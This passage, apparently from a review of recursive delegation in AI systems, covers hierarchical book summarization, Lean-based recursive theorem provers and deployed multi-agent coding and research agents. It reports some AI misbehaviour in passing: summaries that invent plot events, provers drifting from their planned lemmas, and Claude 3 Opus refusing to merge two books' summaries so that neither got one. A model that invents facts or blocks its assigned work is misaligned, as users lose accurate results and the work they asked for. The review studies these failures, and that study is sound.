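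Another test compared the top two levels of summaries. A separate model answered questions about each story using either the root summary or all the summaries one level below it. Its answers scored 18.5 with the root summary and 21.0 with the lower level, on a 0–100 scale of how much their wording overlapped with the correct answers. The last merge had therefore discarded some useful facts, which was unavoidable because it condensed a longer text.

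### How a dance could become an engagement

Wu and colleagues use a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* to show what a call can get wrong when it lacks context. Someone asks the main character for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The leaf call was given too little of the chapter to show this, and its summary described a request for "her hand in marriage".

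Suppose, as an invented continuation, that the next leaf summary correctly states that she accepts and joins him. The first merge combines the two summaries and writes that she accepts a proposal of marriage at a party. The root call has room for only a few events, so it writes that she becomes engaged early in the story. Neither call misread its input, so a labeller who checked each summary against its input would approve both. A detail missing from a leaf summary has led to a false claim about the plot in the root summary, much as the missing teachers led to the wrong answer about the school trip.

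Most leaf errors should disappear on the way up, because most of what the leaves report does. A summary is unlike the long calculations in the compounding formula, where every step has to be right. What matters is whether merging removes false statements faster than true ones. Suppose that a share e of the leaves' statements is false, and that each merge keeps a true statement with probability a and a false one with probability b. If merges add no errors of their own, then after m merges

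odds that a statement is false = e/(1 − e) × (b/a)ᵐ.

With 2% false statements at the leaves and three merges, the share at the root is still 2% if a and b are equal. It falls to about 0.25% if false statements are half as likely as true ones to survive each merge, and rises to 14% if they are twice as likely. The imaginary engagement is more likely to survive a merge because a good summary would keep an engagement and drop a dance. Wentworth's catchy message spreads for the same reason, but this example involves no attempt to persuade anyone.

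Merging can also lose important information even when each call's omissions are reasonable. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of love or resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a major theme of the book. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only when a later chapter explains it. One of the model's summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. An RLM can reduce such losses by keeping the full text in a variable that a call can search again, but the call still has to search for the right details.

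### Merging compared with updating

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared hierarchical merging with incremental updating, using prompts and no further training. Both methods first cut the book into chunks. Hierarchical merging then follows the same steps as the tree that Wu and colleagues used.

In updating, the model summarizes the first chunk, then reads the rest of the book in order, revising a running summary to include what is new in each chunk and compressing it whenever it gets too long. This produces a chain of calls rather than a tree. With books averaging 190,000 tokens and chunks of 4,096, a detail from the opening chapter has to be kept through about 46 updates to reach the final summary, compared with only one rewrite per level in a merging tree.

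GPT-4 had memorized many famous books and could complete some published summaries of them from a few opening words. Chang and colleagues therefore chose 100 books published in the previous year and found no summaries of them online. GPT-4 summarized each book by both methods. Four annotators with proofreading experience then read the summaries, marked anything confusing and wrote a question about it. They made 1,193 annotations, which the researchers sorted into eight types. When annotators checked a set of one another's marks, they agreed with 79.7%.

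| Errors per 100 sentences | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information about a person, object or place | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Missing information about an event | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Unclear or incorrect language | 0.82 | 0.71 |

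Omissions made up 57% of the errors in merging and 65% of those in updating. Merging produced fewer errors of every type except contradictions, where the two methods were nearly equal. Chang and colleagues suggest that updating is harder because the model must decide at each step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary. The longer chain of rewrites could also explain the difference.

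A further test fits both explanations. The researchers had GPT-4 look for the same eight types of error, and its scores closely matched those based on the human annotations. They then increased Claude 2's chunks from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, which cut the number of chunks in an average book from about 93 to three. The share of summary sentences without errors rose from 78.6% to 90.9% with updating but barely changed with merging, going from 91.1% to 90.3%.

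Updating's one clear advantage was its level of detail, which the annotators preferred in 83% of comparisons, against 11% for merging. Overall, they preferred merging by only 54% to 44%.

The annotators had not read the books, so they could judge whether a summary was coherent but not whether it was true. They could notice an omission only if the summary hinted at it. In one summary, a "mysterious man" introduced a character to a movement, and the annotator asked who he was. If the summary had left him out, the annotator would have had no reason to ask. Annotators would also have missed a falsely reported engagement, because the story would still have been coherent.

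### Checking each claim against the book

Checking whether a summary is accurate requires people who know the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 of these novels by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged every claim and, where they could, quoted evidence from the book. Each book took about 11 hours, and the project cost $5,200.

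| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Only five summaries contained nothing but faithful claims. The ranking does not isolate the effect of merging, because the average book had 121,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus could often read a whole book in one chunk. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo is more useful. GPT-4 read the books in dozens of small pieces and GPT-4 Turbo read them in one or a few large ones, yet about 78% of each model's claims were faithful. The two models differ in other ways, but these figures do not suggest that larger pieces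 alone would remove most errors.

Larger chunks may help a model keep events in order. The readers complained about chronology in 33% and 36% of the summaries by the two models with large chunks, and in 46% to 62% of the summaries by each of the other models. But Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the end of the book in at least 20% of its summaries, so reading a whole book at once also has risks. With both large and small chunks, the readers criticized 52% to 85% of each model's summaries for leaving out something important.

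Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the unfaithful claims. Most concerned the state of a character or relationship (39%) or events (32%). In half of all cases, no passage directly contradicted the claim, so the reader had to infer from other evidence that it was false. In one summary, a mother confronts a woman who had sold her daughter's manuscript, but this never happens in the book. A reader has to know that the scene appears nowhere to reject such a claim with confidence.

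The researchers then tested whether models could check claims for faithfulness. They used 723 claims about seven of the books. The readers had rated 69 of these claims as unfaithful. The table gives F1 scores for each kind of claim, where 1 is perfect.

| Checker and the text it received | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no text | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, passages the human reader had quoted | 0.68 | 0.26 |
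| GPT-4 Turbo, passages from a keyword search | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Even the best checker was unreliable at finding false claims, its most important task. Newer models may well do better, but the effect of giving a checker selected passages is still informative. GPT-4 Turbo found false claims better with the whole book than with selected passages, even when a person who knew the answer had chosen them. Ought's judges had the same trouble with short quotations from film reviews. Giving each part of a summary to a separate checker may therefore fail when the evidence is spread across the book.

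### Merging compared with a single long context

By 2025, some models could read a whole novel at once, which raised the question of whether merging summaries was still useful. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) compared merging with summarizing the whole text at once on 194 recent books and 151 sets of US court documents, using the Llama 3.1 models. They also tried to improve merging by passing important sentences from the original text up the tree, either alongside the summaries or in place of them.

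The table shows results for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. The first score in each pair measures how well the summary's facts match those in an expert's summary, and the second measures how well the source text supports the summary.

| Method | Books | Court documents |
|---|---|---|
| One context | 35.2 / 57.9 | 41.5 / 77.6 |
| Plain merging | 42.2 / 57.8 | 48.2 / 76.3 |
| Merging with summaries and original sentences | 45.6 / 58.5 | 49.7 / 79.0 |
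| Merging with original sentences only | 23.5 / 59.7 | 42.7 / 79.9 |

Plain merging captured more of the facts that experts considered important than the single context did, and the source supported both methods' summaries about equally well. With the smaller model (8 billion parameters), merging again captured more of these facts, but its support score was about five points lower than the single context's on books and six points lower on court documents. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the single context, because the model could read only 128,000 tokens and the researchers cut off the rest of each text. The average book had 133,000 tokens, and the average set of court documents had 156,000.

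Adding original sentences to the summaries helped because the model could compare each summary with some of its source text when merging. Using only original sentences worked badly on books. Quotations take up more room than summaries, so fewer events fit, and the results often focused on casual dialogue or scene descriptions. A merging call therefore seems to need both a broad account of events and some of the text that supports it.

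Ou and Lapata checked the claims in summaries of one book by hand. They rated 59.1% of claims as correct with plain merging, 60.0% when the model read the whole book in one context, and 72.7% when merging included sentences from the source. This is very little data. The smallest number of claims that fits both merging percentages is 22 per method, and if that was the number, the improvement was three claims. The study supports adding source text when merging, but it does not show whether merging is more or less faithful than reading the whole book at once.

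The loss of detail in merging is not due to the tree alone, because models also omit details when they summarize without one. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models whole novels in one context and asked for summaries that answered particular questions. For each question, GPT-4o had listed relevant themes, supporting points and details from one part of the book. On questions about meaning, the summaries included on average 85% of the themes, 50% of the supporting points and 17% of the details.

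In the same study, 95% of faithfulness errors were additions that the text did not support, and 5% misreported the text. The 95% figure is probably too high because GPT-4o checked each sentence against a single extract of about 4,000 tokens, so it could count a true detail from another chapter as unsupported. Wu and colleagues saw clearer cases of invention, such as a summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* in which their model mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy.

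### Why summaries reveal little about goals

Subgoal drift had little chance to occur in these trees because the developers had already decided what each call should do. No call had to select a subgoal or check it against the purpose of the whole tree. The prompts also contained no constraint comparable to the twelve teachers that a later call might have failed to apply.

Some summaries had a consistent slant that nobody had asked for. Chang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often added vague sentences about the characters' resilience and determination. Claude 3 Opus favoured the endings of books. These habits are not evidence of emergent goal pursuit, because a single call can produce them, and Claude 3 Opus often read the whole book in one chunk.

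The studies contain one small example of a call that stopped when its input made no sense. For two books, Claude 3 Opus refused to merge the summaries because material from the front and back pages did not fit the story. This resembles the caution that Christiano hopes for, but the harness gave the model no way to ask what the extra material was, and neither book got a summary.

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing whether giving the root a purpose helps the calls below it. For each of 100 questions about stories, they added the question to the prompt of every call in the tree. Each call was supposed to answer the question if it could and otherwise summarize any relevant information. The researchers judged that 29 of the resulting root texts answered the question correctly, compared with 10 when the calls summarized without seeing the question. The ordinary summaries had evidently dropped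 many facts that the calls would have kept with the question in their prompts. However, the harness copied the question into every prompt, so no call could lose or change it.

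## Recursive theorem proving with formal checkers

A false claim in a book summary can reach the root of the tree because checking it may require someone who has read the whole book. In formal mathematics, a program can check every answer in the tree. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Isabelle and Rocq are similar systems. With such a formal checker, a model can divide a theorem into lemmas (smaller results that help prove it), and nobody has to trust the model's work on any of them.

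### An outline with gaps

Language models are often better at planning a formal proof than at writing it out. *Planning to Hammer*, a 2026 paper on Rocq, gives the example of a theorem about graphs that requires a certain quantity to equal n. All eight of GPT-5.2's attempts followed the human proof's plan of showing that the quantity is at most n and at least n. But the plan needed about ten more lemmas and 176 lines of code, which the model could not write in one pass. Some attempts left gaps, which Rocq's kernel rejects.

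Recursive provers turn such gaps into sub-calls. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that its system found, and the outline below simplifies the top level of that proof. The theorem is that if n is a positive whole number and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, then n is 42.

```
theorem find_n (n : ℕ) (h0 : 0 < n)
    (h1 : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) : n = 42 := by
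  have fraction : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ)
      = (41*n + 42) / (42*n) := by sorry
  have divides : 42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := by sorry
  have one : ∀ k : ℕ, 41*n + 42 = k*(42*n) → k = 1 := by sorry
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := divides
  have hk1 : k = 1 := one k (by linarith)
  rw [hk1] at hk
  omega
```

The word "sorry" is a placeholder that makes Lean accept a lemma provisionally. The first lemma writes the sum as a single fraction. The second states that 42n divides 41n + 42, and the third that the quotient must be 1. The last four lines conclude that 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42. Lean checks these lines and confirms that the three lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem. Each lemma then becomes a problem for a sub-call. If several attempts at a lemma fail, the system writes an outline for that lemma too.

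Mathematicians have many standard ways to divide a proof. The prompt in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) lists several, such as proving each case separately or proving A = D by showing that A = B, B = C and C = D. Wentworth's claim that good divisions are scarce therefore holds less well in mathematics than in fields like product design.

Lean also limits the damage from a bad handoff. Hilbert's main model hands over a lemma by rewriting it as an independent theorem with the facts it needs. Suppose the handoff for "fraction" omits the condition that n is positive. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so for n = 0 the left side equals 41/42 and the right side equals 0. The lemma is then false, so no sub-call can prove it. If the handoff instead adds an assumption that the parent can't justify, a sub-call may prove the lemma, but Lean will reject the parent's attempt to use it. Leaving out a condition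 can therefore only waste effort, unlike leaving out the twelve teachers, which gave the school a wrong answer.

### Why errors do not compound

If Lean accepts an outline showing that lemmas L₁, …, Lₘ together imply theorem T, and also accepts a proof of every lemma, then T is proved. The same reasoning applies at any depth to lemmas that have their own outlines, down to the leaves, whose proofs Lean checks directly. The system described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also runs Lean on the combined proof. A mistake anywhere in the tree can leave the theorem unproved, but it cannot produce an accepted proof of something false unless the checker itself has a fault.

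Errors still affect how often the system succeeds. If each attempt at a lemma succeeds independently with probability p, and the system makes up to r attempts at each of s lemmas, then

P(all s lemmas proved) = [1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ˢ.

With p = 0.1 and up to 100 attempts at each of 100 lemmas, the probability of proving them all is 99.7% if attempts are independent. In practice they are not independent, and the model cannot prove some lemmas.

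Hilbert's longest proof on a set of university competition problems has more than 15,000 lines. Even at 99.9% accuracy per line, an unchecked argument of that length would almost certainly contain an error.

### The provers

POETRY, the system in *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), used a small model with 1.3 billion parameters to write proofs in Isabelle. It searched for a complete proof outline at one level before working on the lemmas at the next level. It solved 42.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of 488 formal problems mostly from school mathematics competitions.

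*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used decomposition to produce training data. A large general model wrote proof outlines, and a seven-billion-parameter prover tried to prove each lemma, using the earlier ones as premises. The researchers collected hundreds of problems that the small prover could solve only when they were split into lemmas, and trained a larger model on the assembled proofs. The trained model writes a whole proof in one context, so its scores do not measure how well a call tree performs. During training, its proofs often departed from the plan it had just written, a mild form of subgoal drift. The researchers penalized proofs that left out planned lemmas, and report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

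Hilbert divides a theorem into a tree of lemmas while solving it, to a maximum depth of 5. A specialized prover first makes four attempts at the theorem. If they fail, a general model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version) searches Lean's library for useful results, writes an informal proof and turns it into an outline of lemmas. The prover then makes four attempts at each lemma. If those fail too, the general model judges whether the lemma is true, tries to write a short proof, and divides the lemma again if that doesn't work. Hilbert averaged 939 model calls on the miniF2F problems that needed decomposition, and the hardest took 11,300.

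Several provers from 2026 are designed to avoid wasted work. *MechMath* (2026) locates the errors in a failed proof and divides the problem there. Its paper reports the same miniF2F score as Hilbert's with 512 calls instead of 11,300, but 11,300 is Hilbert's maximum rather than its average. *LEAP* (2026) keeps every outline and lemma in one shared graph, so a lemma proved in one branch is available to the others. A theorem is proved once all the lemmas in any one of its outlines are proved. Strong HCH also has a shared memory, through which a mistake could spread between branches, but a lemma that Lean has accepted is safe to reuse wherever its premises hold.

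| System | miniF2F test problems | PutnamBench | Putnam 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POETRY | 42.2% | | |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 | |
| Hilbert | 99.2% | 462 of 660 | 4 of 12 |
| MechMath | 99.2% | | 11 of 12 |
| LEAP | | | 12 of 12 |

The last two columns use problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. The compute budgets differ widely, from one search per problem for POETRY to as many as 8,192 attempts at each miniF2F problem for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Hilbert solved 462 problems over repeated runs, with no record of the total compute used, and a single run solved 55.9%. Successful proofs in that run took a median of 817 model calls, but a few hard problems raised the average to 5,352.

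LEAP's developers ran Hilbert on the 2025 problems for up to seven days per attempt, and suggest that Hilbert repeated work on related lemmas. Newer models may also explain some of LEAP's lead. According to a leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), Aleph Prover had solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems by January 2026, at an average cost of $68. The leaderboard records budgets but doesn't measure how much recursion contributed.

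### Turning recursion off

POETRY provides the cleanest comparison, with a second model trained on the same proofs without the placeholders, so that it had to search for each proof one step at a time. Recursion raised the average score on miniF2F by 3.9 percentage points, from 38.3% to 42.2%. On a set of theorems from Isabelle's libraries it added only 0.7 points, because most of those theorems have proofs with a single level. Among the theorems whose human proofs had several levels, the score rose from 11.1% to 13.6%. The longest proof found grew from 10 steps to 26. The paper's headline gain of 5.1 points is measured against an earlier system, so it is not the effect of recursion alone.

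Hilbert solved about 75% of miniF2F at depth 0 and 98.4% at depth 2. The gain looks much larger for Hilbert partly because the specialized prover made only four attempts at depth 0, without Gemini. Raising the depth limit from 2 to 5 solved two more of the 244 test problems, giving Hilbert its best score of 99.2%. The same prover reached 92.2% alone with 8,192 attempts, and Gemini's help could explain part of the remaining seven-point gap.

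Hilbert's score depends more on the model that divides the problem than on the one that proves the lemmas. Replacing the prover with a much smaller one lowered the miniF2F score by 0.8 points. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which divides the problem, with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, lowered it by 8.4 points. On PutnamBench, Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b solved 13.3% of the problems, about the same as the specialized prover alone. In 87% of its failures, it stopped while trying to write a valid outline. With Gemini, 27% of failures came at that stage, and 45% came while proving the lemmas. Recursion seems to add little until a model can divide a problem well, as the experiments with Recursive Language Models also suggested.

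Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 2025 Putnam problems when it had to write each proof in one pass, even with 128 attempts, while LEAP solved all twelve. LEAP also uses feedback from Lean between attempts, so this difference cannot be attributed to recursion alone either.

### What the parent keeps from a failed attempt

When a division fails, the parent needs to avoid repeating it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level computer science, does this with a prompt that shows the model the goals above the current one in the tree and a list of earlier divisions. The prompt instructs the model to treat all the listed divisions as failures and not to propose them again in different words.

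Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested how much of a failed attempt to keep. Each of the 423 tasks required a model to write code in Lean and prove that the code met a specification. A parent agent suggested strategies and sub-agents tried them, with a limit of 50 model calls per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| What the system kept | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
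|---|---|---|
| Partial proofs and short reports | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| The same, with the option to resume a sub-agent | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Full records, but new sub-agents started without them | 81.8% | 49.9% |
| Full records, which new sub-agents could inherit | 88.2% | 54.8% |
| One agent working alone | 95.0% | 57.0% |

The step from 66.4% to 81.8% does not isolate the value of full records, because Yao also doubled the number of turns per sub-agent and had the parent start sub-agents one at a time. The step from 81.8% to 88.2% is more informative, though the parent's instructions changed too. After a first failure, new GPT-5.4 sub-agents averaged 15.1 library searches when they started without the earlier record and 7.0 when they could inherit one. They solved about 18% of the tasks either way. Inheriting the record seems to have saved time rather than made a new strategy more likely to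 work.

In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, old conclusions in copied histories misled a small model. Copied histories may do less harm here because the record includes Lean's result for each failed attempt.

The single agent still did best. On the 62 hardest tasks, which involved arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 solved 87.1% alone and 72.6% with the best tree. Yao suggests that the work needed many small corrections to one approach, and that each decision by the parent interrupted it. These trees mostly explored rival strategies instead of proving separate lemmas, so the result is only weak evidence against dividing a proof into parts. But it does show that a single agent with a checker can be a strong baseline.

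### False, hard and useless lemmas

When the checker accepts an outline, it has verified that the lemmas imply the theorem, but not that the lemmas are true. In an example from *Proving Theorems Recursively*, a model could try to prove that a + b = b + a by proposing the lemma a = b. The checker accepts this outline because the theorem follows from the lemma, but the lemma is false in general.

When a prover fails on a lemma, the lemma may be false or merely hard. Suppose one lemma in ten is false and the prover succeeds on 60% of the true ones. After a failure, the chance that the lemma is false is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 22%. A system that gave up on every lemma it failed to prove would therefore discard mostly true ones.

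Hilbert therefore uses Gemini as a judge. Varambally and colleagues report that Gemini often found missing conditions, or lemmas that were wrong because of how Lean handles whole numbers. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) gives this job to a separate agent, which can read the work but not edit it and answers one true-or-false question at a time. If that agent judges a statement false, the planning agent has to revise the plan. A judge can be wrong, but its mistakes only waste time, because every accepted proof still has to pass Lean.

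In *TheoremForge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash classified 520 failed outlines. It attributed 79.6% to poor divisions, in which the lemmas were disconnected or left too large a leap, and 19.4% to mathematical errors, which include false lemmas. The paper warns that these classifications, made by a model, show only a general trend. They also cover only failed outlines, so they do not give the share of all lemmas that are false. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025), which concerns a language for specifying software, tested for false lemmas by trying to prove the negation of each one. This caught none that the existing checks had missed. False lemmas may have been rare in those tests, but a false lemma can also go undetected when the system fails to prove its negation.

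A true lemma may be harder to prove than the theorem. Lean would accept an outline whose only lemma is the theorem itself. Hilbert's prompt instructs the model to make each lemma simpler than the original problem, but no program enforces this. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) has a model estimate how hard each step will be to write in Lean before work on it begins. Unnecessary lemmas are also a problem, because Hilbert drops an outline if any of its lemmas remains unproved, even one the argument didn't need.

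### Proving the wrong statement

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, not with the question that someone had in mind. The school could ask Lean to verify this theorem about its trip:

```
theorem trip_is_affordable :
    192 / 45 * 400 + 180 * 6 < 3000 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts the proof even though the total is wrong. The prices are right and the statement counts all 192 travellers, but Lean treats the figures as whole numbers and rounds the result of division down, so 192 / 45 is 4. The total comes to $2,680 instead of $3,080, and twelve people have no seat. Hilbert's prompts include a warning against this kind of division.

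The damage from a mistranslation depends on where it occurs. The system in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) states its lemmas in ordinary language, then produces four Lean versions of each and has a model choose the closest match. If that choice is wrong, the lemma may be useless, but the final proof still has to establish the original theorem. If the root theorem is mistranslated, the answer will be wrong even if every later check succeeds.

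Such mistakes occur even in benchmarks. MechMath's developers tested it on 40 number theory problems from ProverBench, which Ren and colleagues released, and report that it identified four as erroneous. Ren and colleagues started from a corrected edition of miniF2F and still made three further revisions to its 488 problems. These counts probably miss some errors, because a prover is likely to expose a false statement but will simply solve a problem that a mistranslation has made easier. They also don't measure how often a model mistranslates a new question.

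### What a checker replaces in HCH

A parent in HCH has to decide whether to believe each answer it receives, whereas a parent in a recursive prover can check a proof with Lean. The validity of an accepted proof therefore doesn't depend on the competence or motives of the sub-call that wrote it. Lean would reject Wentworth's catchy message as a proof, but the message could still influence steps that depend on a model's judgment, such as deciding whether a lemma is worth pursuing or whether a translation is faithful.

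These provers support Wentworth's greater optimism about mathematics, but most questions people would want to ask HCH cannot be checked this way. Questions about what a user values, or whether a plan respects the user's wishes, have no agreed formal statement for a checker to use. In the school's case, Lean can verify the arithmetic once someone has decided who is travelling and that everyone needs a seat, but both versions of the mistake arose before that point.

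## Observations of deployed multi-agent systems

Companies now sell systems in which one agent delegates work to others, usually work that no formal checker can verify. Some of that work is large, and *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in May 2026 about one in four sampled users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had given it a job that would take a person at least eight hours.

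Deployed multi-agent systems show which failures occur when nobody has chosen the task to suit the method, but they provide weaker evidence about causes. Developers often change models, prompts and tools together, and seldom publish a comparison with the same task done without delegation. They also have products to sell and may not review the whole record. Anthropic, for example, monitors how its agents interact but does not read the conversations, to protect users' privacy.

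### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five sub-agents at once, each with its own context and search tools. When they report back, the lead agent either starts more sub-agents or writes the answer. It cannot steer the sub-agents while they work, and they cannot coordinate with one another. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

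On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent failed after slow, sequential searches, while the lead agent succeeded by dividing the job among sub-agents. Each company's board can be looked up independently, so this task divides more cleanly than most.

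The test does not separate the effect of delegation from the effect of extra computation. Anthropic says its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat, which is nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic takes this as support for its design, because separate contexts let a system use more tokens than one agent can. The figure is equally consistent with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, in which many of the wins for teams disappeared once a single agent could sample several answers.

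In early versions, agents started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources, and distracted one another with updates. Many of the lead agent's instructions were too short. When it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each had interpreted its instruction reasonably, but none could see what the others had chosen. The developers then taught the lead agent to give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules to the prompt about how much effort to use, from one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

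Human testers found a problem that automated tests had missed. The agents consistently chose web pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Giving the agents advice on judging sources helped correct this. Additional sub-agents would probably have made the same choices.

Anthropic also writes that multi-agent systems have "emergent behaviors", giving the example that a small change to the lead agent can unpredictably change what the sub-agents do. This shows that a tree is sensitive to changes at its root, but it is not an example of emergent goal pursuit.

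### Cognition's advice, and its revision

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice a day before Anthropic's account appeared. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a system that has to copy the game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent misunderstands its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two. Yan argues that sending every sub-agent the original request would not be enough, because the details needed to interpret it may be spread across a long conversation and the results of earlier tool calls, so he recommends sharing the full record.

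Even then, two sub-agents working in parallel can choose different visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan's default is therefore a single agent in one context, with a separate model to compress the history when it grows too long. The example is invented and the post contains no measurements, but a perfect handoff from parent to child would not prevent the error it describes. Siblings in weak HCH cannot see each other's work either. They may be more likely to make the same unstated assumptions because they are copies of one person, but this is not guaranteed.

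The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic itself warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Its sub-agents only read and report. If two of them disagree, the lead agent can compare their findings, but two pieces of code built on conflicting assumptions may have to be rewritten.

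Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some designs now worked, provided that only one agent writes and the others advise or criticize. In one, a second agent reviews Devin's code before a person sees it. It finds an average of two bugs per submission, about 58% of them severe, and works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's context. Yan thinks the reviewer performs better because its context is shorter. The reviewer can also question a choice the coding agent made because the user's instruction was mistaken.

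This reverses the earlier advice to share everything, at least for checking. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context and does not say how many reports are false alarms. He also expects two agents running the same model to share little bias, but studies of model judges found that the judges' errors overlapped heavily. Those judges usually read the same text, while Devin's reviewer works from different text than the coding agent did, which may reduce the overlap. The reviewer's independence also means that it does not know what the user asked for, so the coding agent has to decide which of the reviewer's objections matter.

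Cognition also let a small, cheap model consult a stronger one when the work became difficult. The small model was bad at recognizing when to ask and what to ask about. Christiano's hope for caution depends on a similar skill. The arrangement worked well only when both models were strong. According to Yan, Anthropic has since begun testing a similar feature.

Devin can now act as a manager that divides a large job among child Devins. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and assumed that their children could see information that the children had no access to. Children did not report discoveries that should have changed a sibling's work. Yan says that each problem took dedicated work to fix and that Cognition is still improving on all of them, but he does not say how often any of them occurred. The mistaken assumption about shared information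 could easily produce the school trip error, with a parent leaving out the teachers because it assumes the bus call already has that information.

### The price of delegating every subtask

Xiang and colleagues studied recursive delegation in Codex, though on benchmark tasks rather than customers' work. One task was to update the code of Nushell, a command-line shell, to a new version. In one stage, the parent agent tried fourteen times to create child agents and made twelve calls to wait for them. Three of the attempts to create a child failed because too many were already running. When the next step depended on a child's result, the parent had to wait.

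Their alternative, Spine, has the agent mark the start and end of a subtask but normally do the work itself. When the subtask ends, the harness replaces the subtask's details in the agent's context with the result. The result is as short as what a sub-call would return, but there is no handoff, because the agent starts the subtask with everything already in its context. An agent that priced the buses this way would still have had the information about the twelve teachers.

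The researchers compared the systems on 98 stages of seven coding projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Score | Stages completed | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38.1% | 14 | 1,072 million | $681 |
| Codex with recursive sub-agents | 42.4% | 17 | 2,140 million | $1,750 |
| Codex with Spine | 42.6% | 19 | 641 million | $461 |

Recursive sub-agents completed three more stages than plain Codex but cost 2.6 times as much, and the difference in stages could easily be due to chance. Child agents made about three quarters of the model requests. This system used a child agent for every subtask, however small, so one that delegated more selectively would cost less. Spine's similar score suggests that much of the benefit of a call tree in this kind of work comes from keeping finished details out of the context, which does not require a second agent.

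### A rule against endless delegation

An agent can also pass its entire task to a sub-agent, which does the same, so the work never gets done. The same thing happens in HCH if Hugh only passes each question on to the machine. Recursive Language Models avoid this problem with a fixed limit on depth.

Volt, the coding agent in *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), uses a different guard. A sub-agent that wants to start another must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it cannot name anything it is keeping, the harness rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work directly. The rule does not apply to the root, read-only agents that cannot start others, or agents that split their work among parallel siblings.

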